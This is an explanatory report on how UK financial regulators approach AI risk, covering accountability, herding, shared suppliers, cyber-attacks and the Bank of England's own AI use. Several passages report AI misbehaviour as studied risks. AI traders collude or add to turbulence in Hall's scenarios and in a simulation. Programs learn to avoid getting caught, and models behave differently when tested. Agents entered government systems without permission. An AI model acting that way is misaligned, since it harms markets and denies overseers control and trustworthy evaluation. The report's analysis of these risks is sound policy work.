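The senior managers' regime, like most British financial regulation, applies regardless of the technology a firm uses. A manager answers for bad lending whether the cause was a careless employee, a faulty spreadsheet or an AI model. Breeden called this a sensible place to start, because rules that focus on outcomes do not require regulators to foresee how technology will develop. A detailed AI rule written in 2019 might have covered credit-scoring models but included nothing useful about chatbots.

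In 2024 she thought the approach had worked "pretty well" so far, and noted that firms had been quite cautious in how they used AI. The approach may have worked partly because firms were using AI mainly for low-risk tasks, and it may work less well once they use it for important decisions.

The weak point is the assumption that people act and models only advise them. Breeden acknowledged in the same speech that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous, evolving models". Under the usual approach to model risk, a bank studies how a model turns inputs into outputs, approves it for a particular purpose and reviews it later. That works for a loan-pricing formula but much less well for an AI agent, because the agent chooses its own series of actions and may never repeat it.

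Firms have told the Bank much the same thing. At roundtables in late 2025, several participants said that the conventional approach was not effective for complex generative and agentic AI, according to *SMCR compliance*, a blog post by the software company Aveni. The main alternative is to judge a system by its behaviour, which means testing it on many cases, restricting what it can do and watching its results. Behavioural tests are good at catching frequent mistakes, like the recruitment tool's bias, but worse at catching the one in the mortgage example, which would show up only when house prices fell.

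The PRA has tried to fit AI into its general rules. Its principles on model risk, issued to banks in 2023, cover quantitative models of every kind but include factors relevant to AI. Respondents to the discussion paper warned that the principles might not ensure that firms fully understand models they buy from others. A bank can demand documents from a supplier but may not see how the supplier trained the model.

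### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in its *15th Report*, published on 20 January 2026, that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime*. The committee described the authorities' approach as "wait and see". It called for practical FCA guidance on how senior managers would answer for harm caused by AI, stress tests specific to AI, and quicker action to bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight.

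In the Bank's reply of 1 April, Breeden supported her rejection of that phrase by listing the Bank's work on AI. The PRA had made AI a priority for its supervisors and had met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how the 2023 principles applied to AI, including explainability, independent validation and monitoring after a model goes into use. The Bank intended to build on those principles during 2026. Another group was studying explainability in generative AI. Breeden said the industry had specifically welcomed the PRA's approach. She added that the Bank was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review and would "not hesitate to act when justified".

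The Bank had been busy, but most of the items on the list are surveys, meetings and analysis. The firmest item on firms' own use of AI is the set of principles from 2023, which predates the spread of AI agents. The committee's phrase is therefore unfair to the Bank's effort, though it describes the Bank's rules fairly accurately. Waiting can be reasonable when a technology changes every few months, and Breeden said there was no evidence yet that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. She also said the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". Industry approval of the Bank's approach is weak evidence for it, because firms have an obvious interest in flexible rules.

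Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the committee published the reply on 16 April, along with those of the Treasury and the FCA. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not seem to consider the matter closed. In remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, she cited Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast AI was moving, and said it had never been more important for the authorities to be proactive.

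### When no person approves each action

A common answer to both problems is to keep a human in the loop, so that a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. Proudman recommended this for certain cases in 2019. In 2024 Breeden wanted to work out where firms needed it and where they could fully automate decisions.

By 2026 officials were less confident in keeping a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that in May executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. On 30 June Breeden told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". An agent may take thousands of small steps in the time a person needs to read about one. A bank that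 slows the agent down so that somebody can approve each step loses most of the benefit, and an employee who has to approve hundreds of steps a day will soon stop reading them.

Breeden added that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". Seers reported this as a sign that the Bank saw a need for bespoke AI regulation, a potential shift after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. That reading is understandable but goes further than the speech, since Breeden did not propose a rule and better governance could also come from guidance or industry standards. Her remark that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous AI was nearly the same as one she made in 2024. Her view of human approval had changed, however. In 2024 she had still treated it as something regulators might require in the right places.

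The FCA has since chosen to adapt the existing rules. The Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effects that the FCA published in July, found that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound" and did not propose a separate AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). However, the review predicted that the senior managers' regime would be among those to come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them (Freshfields, 2026). It recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation.

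On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and its schemes for testing AI. The guidance was meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expected. A manager may learn from such examples what other firms did well but still not know how much would have been enough.

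In November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly issued practices for dealing with AI-assisted cyber-attacks, but Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) described them as non-binding. On 24 November the FCA set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A bank therefore cannot defend itself by blaming the agent. Its managers will need to show that they set sensible limits beforehand, kept records of what the agent did and could stop it in time.

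## Risks to the financial system as a whole

A bank or fund can understand its models, supervise them well and still add to a risk to the financial system that nobody inside the firm can see. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the assessment of AI that Breeden had promised in Hong Kong, the FPC said that firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider how their actions affect the financial system. For example, a fund that sells in a falling market protects its own investors. It has no reason to consider the losses its sale causes for other holders of the same asset, and it usually cannot tell how many of them are about to sell too.

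### Traders that act alike

Borrowing can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose a fund has £10 million of its own money, borrows £90 million and buys £100 million of bonds. Its lender limits its bond holdings to ten times its own money. If the bonds fall by 2%, the fund loses £2 million, a fifth of its own money. It can now hold only £80 million of bonds, so it must sell £18 million of the £98 million it has left. One sale of that size would barely affect the price, but if fifty such funds bought the same bonds because their models produced the same recommendation, they would have to sell £900 million between them, which would lower the price again and force more sales.

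Something similar happened without AI in autumn 2022, when pension funds that had borrowed to invest in British government bonds unwound their positions and the Bank had to buy bonds to stop the sell-off. AI would make such episodes worse if it led more funds to hold the same assets. Breeden thought in 2024 that it might, because many traders could end up using the same models from a few suppliers.

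In *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024) expected traders to become more alike even if each firm built its own model. He imagined a trading program, "Val", that estimates what assets are worth, then buys underpriced ones and sells overpriced ones. If Val does better than people, investors move their money to it and human traders leave the market. In this scenario, prices become more accurate in normal times. But once firms agree on the best design, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one, and as more money competes for the same profits, funds have to borrow more to maintain their returns.

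Hall had seen something similar as a young trader in the 1990s. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners, was making large profits, and its rivals hired mathematicians to do the same. The fund almost collapsed after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

Hall also worried about sudden mistakes. Researchers had altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would not notice, and a neural network then identified it with great confidence as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices might similarly change a model's advice from "buy" to "strong sell". A manager would struggle to tell whether the new advice was an error or reflected a real discovery.

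Hall's other imaginary program, "Flo", tries to predict what traders will do rather than what assets are worth. It might learn that it makes the most money when markets are turbulent, and start adding to the turbulence. It might also learn to collude with other programs without being told to. Breeden repeated both concerns in Hong Kong. She said that exploiting weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies could be rational for each model and still destabilise the market.

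Some experimental evidence suggests that AI traders can collude. Hall cited a simulation by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders, in some conditions, earned almost as much as a full cartel would. When prices contained little random noise, the traders learned to cooperate until a price movement triggered retaliation. When there was a lot of noise, they learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases prices became less informative and the market became less liquid (harder to trade in). The experiment does not show that AI traders herd, because holding back is almost the opposite of rushing to sell together.

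The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are studying herding together. In Project Logos, they put agents built on language models into a simulated market to find out which design features make the agents follow one another. When Breeden described the work in June 2026, she gave no results.

Herding by advanced AI traders in real markets is therefore still conjecture. The closest real cases are flash crashes, in which simpler high-speed programs set off waves of selling. In 2025 the FPC found that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread, and that trading firms using neural networks mostly kept them within fixed rules, with a person in the loop. In their experiments, the firms had generally found no single technique that worked best across a range of tasks, which counts against Hall's prediction for now. Hall told a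 parliamentary committee that October that AI in finance was not yet a systemic risk but needed constant vigilance (Gerace, 2025, *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*). By June 2026 trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden.

AI could also make markets safer. The FPC noted that better use of data might help funds avoid the losses that force them to sell, and that investment managers could offer clients more varied portfolios.

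### Safeguards for trading

Hall proposed three kinds of safeguard:

- **Training and control.** Firms should test trading programs in simulated markets alongside other programs, set tight limits on their risks and losses, watch them constantly and be able to switch them off.
- **Alignment with the rules.** Firms should train the programs to follow the regulators' rule book, and keep reinforcing the training so that the programs do not forget it. Hall took this idea from a method that Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model learns to follow a written "constitution".
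- **Stress testing.** Firms and regulators should put the programs through extreme scenarios to find out how they react, including whether they have a hidden tendency to amplify shocks. They should repeat the tests, because a program's behaviour may change.

Hall recognised that a program might learn to avoid getting caught instead of obeying the rules. Hall also pointed out that loss limits, which protect a firm by making it sell when prices fall, may lead many firms with similar limits to sell at once. A safeguard that works for one fund can therefore cause the problem in the bond example.

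That is a good reason to have tools that work on the whole market. In Sintra, Breeden asked whether markets needed something like circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, or a kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A pause would give people time to find the fault, but funds that owed money might still have to sell when trading resumed. Limits on borrowing deal with this more directly. A fund that had bought the same £100 million of bonds with £50 million of its own money could take the 2% loss without selling anything. The FPC said its existing work on borrowing by funds might need to change if AI made trading much more correlated.

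The Bank has already run a stress test, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in which financial firms reported how they would react to a shock and then to one another's reactions. Breeden wants to extend such exercises to AI traders. Testing the AI traders themselves could reveal more than asking managers what they would do, because the managers may not know how their models would behave.

AI agents may also start making payments for consumers, who so far use them mainly for recommendations. Breeden asked how customers could safely authorise an agent to make many purchases, who would be liable for mistaken or fraudulent ones, and how to prevent AI companies and payment systems from building incompatible networks. She left these questions to regulators and industry standards bodies.

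### Shared suppliers

In the 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, the top three providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models that firms used, up from 18% in 2022. Breeden expected this kind of concentration because advanced models are very expensive to build. The 44% excludes models that firms build themselves. Third parties accounted for only about a third of AI uses, so the three providers may have been behind roughly 15% of all uses. The sample changed between surveys, which may explain part of the rise.

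If a supplier's service fails, many banks could lose customer service or time-critical payments at once. The service could also keep running but produce the same error at every firm that uses it. The FPC gave the example of a hidden error in software components or data that many lenders share. The lenders would all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply, then cut lending together when the losses appeared. The committee compared this to the shared mispricing of risk before 2008. Open-source models would reduce firms' dependence on a few suppliers, but a flaw in a popular model could still affect many firms.

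Outages at shared suppliers have already happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services. In October 2025 a cloud failure affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. These outages are good evidence that one fault can reach many firms, but neither was a failure of an AI model, and a crisis caused by many banks relying on the same bad model remains conjecture.

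The critical third party regime is the main tool for dealing with outages. The Treasury's first designations were Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA were to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, although oversight of the cloud companies may help if a bank uses an AI model through one of them.

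The regime is much less useful against wrong answers from AI models. Breeden said in 2024 that it is meant to deal with failure or disruption at a supplier. The bank is responsible for checking the quality of a model it buys, but may not be able to see how the model works. She said the authorities might eventually need to impose some requirements directly on model providers, particularly if firms came to rely on their models for trading or for assessing major risks.

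### Cyber-attacks and repairs

Frontier AI can find flaws in software much faster than people can. This helps a bank's security staff if they find the flaws before criminals do. But someone then has to repair each flaw, test the repair and install it in systems that customers use all day. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos Preview model had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software alone. Some of those may be harmless, but checking them still takes staff time.

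In a letter to the Treasury Committee's chair on 9 July, Bailey (2026) said that the software repairs could become a systemic risk even without an attack. Firms and suppliers that change their systems faster and more often will make more mistakes, and the CrowdStrike update showed how far one mistake can spread. Slow repairs are dangerous too, because publishing a repair can alert criminals to the flaw in systems that have not yet been repaired. Banks therefore have to work faster and more carefully, which will be difficult for those with old and complicated systems.

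The FPC used three scenarios to consider how the balance between attackers and defenders might change. Bailey said the balance depends on how quickly firms improve their repairs, whether new AI abilities are more useful for attack or defence, and how soon criminals get hold of the best models. Breeden had warned in June that open models might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people could get around the open models' safeguards.

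Bailey also wrote in his letter that success in a simulation did not by itself show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target. He cited other evidence suggesting that models struggled to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions. They could also be expensive to use at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. Bailey warned that these limits might not last.

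Bailey wrote that frontier models had already overcome limits that once seemed important, and that further progress could quickly reduce the remaining ones. As more people got access to the models, preventing attacks would depend on guardrails that were not always reliable. In June Breeden had cited a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, of a "step change" in the cyber abilities of AI agents. Bailey wrote before the institute published its December 2026 test results, so his doubts may already be out of date.

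No AI-assisted attack has caused a system-wide financial crisis. The FPC said in 2025 that recent ransomware attacks, in which criminals demand money to restore a victim's systems, had hit several financial firms and suppliers without threatening financial stability. But the authorities became more worried in 2026. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told firms how to prepare for attacks that use frontier AI. In July the Bank called AI a growing threat to financial stability, citing both cyber-attacks and investors' heavy bets on the technology (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*).

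Since no bank can block every attack, Bailey and Breeden both want banks to recover faster. Breeden suggested three possibilities in Sintra. One bank might take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. Important firms might keep completely separate back-up systems, or they might have to show that they can quickly rebuild a damaged system on empty machines ("bare metal"). Separate back-ups would cost a lot and might contain the same flaw as the main system if they ran the same software. Bailey's letter said the Bank was still considering whether to expect such measures. He also wanted cyber stress tests to focus more on disruption at several firms at once, because a plan to borrow a competitor's systems fails if the competitor is down too.

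### Bailey's change of emphasis

Bailey's public remarks on the dangers of AI became more urgent over about three years. In December 2023 he said that AI was "not out of control" as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though it could be very hard to understand what the "black box" produced, PYMNTS reported. He made his October 2025 remark to "the alarmists" in *Investment in Scotland* (Bailey, 2025), a speech encouraging businesses to invest. Just before that remark, he said policymakers had to understand what AI could and could not deliver, and where it might create wider problems. He was criticising people who publicise problems without helping to solve them, rather than denying that the problems exist.

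In April 2026, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said central banks had to understand quickly what a new Anthropic model meant for cyber security (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). In a July letter to Parliament, he called the dangers "a very serious set of risks". Two weeks later, he agreed with a Daily Mail writer that frontier AI was a serious matter, but called the writer's claim that the Bank's defences were unsophisticated "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" (Bailey, *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, 2026). In the same letter, he said the Bank wanted more international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment (quoted in Investment International, *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*).

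Bailey looked beyond finance in his article of 30 September, writing that the most advanced models were improving themselves and that, without effective means of intervention, the process "resembles a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". A powerful enough system of this kind could reduce society's ability to oversee it. Ingham noted that AI companies had been disclosing more cases of agents acting unexpectedly, including OpenAI agents that got into Australian government systems without permission.

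In Scotland, Bailey had talked mainly about an investment opportunity, but a year later he was asking whether people could keep control of AI. He could fairly say that he was taking his own advice, since he proposed a remedy as well as describing a danger.

Bailey's remedy was to test models first and perhaps regulate later. That order is defensible, because lawmakers cannot write a good safety standard until somebody knows how to measure what it requires. But testing alone cannot ensure that intervention is "both possible and effective", as Bailey wanted. Somebody must have the power to delay or withdraw a model that fails, and without a law that decision may stay with the company selling it. Tests can also mislead, because some models behave differently when people are testing them, as Breeden had pointed out in June.

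### The Bank's own use of AI

Bank of England officials discussed AI as a tool for supervisors before they said much about its use by banks. Proudman's 2018 speech *Cyborg supervision* was about combining software with supervisors' judgement. In *Supervisor-centred automation* (2020), he argued that automation should support that judgement rather than replace it.

By the time of his 2024 speech, Benford could point to more than 100 research and data projects at the Bank that had used older forms of AI. Staff had used them to forecast inflation and bank distress, and to study job adverts and the Bank's letters to the firms it supervises. He set seven criteria for the Bank's own AI, whose initials spell TRUSTED:

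- Targeted
- Reliable
- Understood
- Secure
- Tested, including under stress, to find out how a model behaves in a range of scenarios
- Ethical
- Durable, meaning that the benefits exceed the costs of buying or building the system and maintaining it

By April 2025 the Bank was giving staff AI assistants for summarising documents, taking meeting notes and writing code. It was also building tools to help PRA supervisors search large collections of documents and its regional agents draw lessons from company visits. An internal committee on AI and data ethics is accountable for this work. Bailey has said the Bank's use of AI is still limited and everyday use will take some time, according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'*.

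Breeden's most ambitious idea is a "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer simulation of how its participants affect one another. AI agents could combine many kinds of data and use the twin to work out how a crisis might develop. In the bond example, it might warn the Bank that fifty funds would have to sell the same bonds after a 2% fall. The Bank would first need to know what the funds held, how much they had borrowed and how their trading models would react. Much of that information belongs to hedge funds and other firms that the PRA does not supervise. The Bank would also have to choose its AI carefully, because a warning system built on the same foundation model as the funds' trading programs might miss the same dangers.
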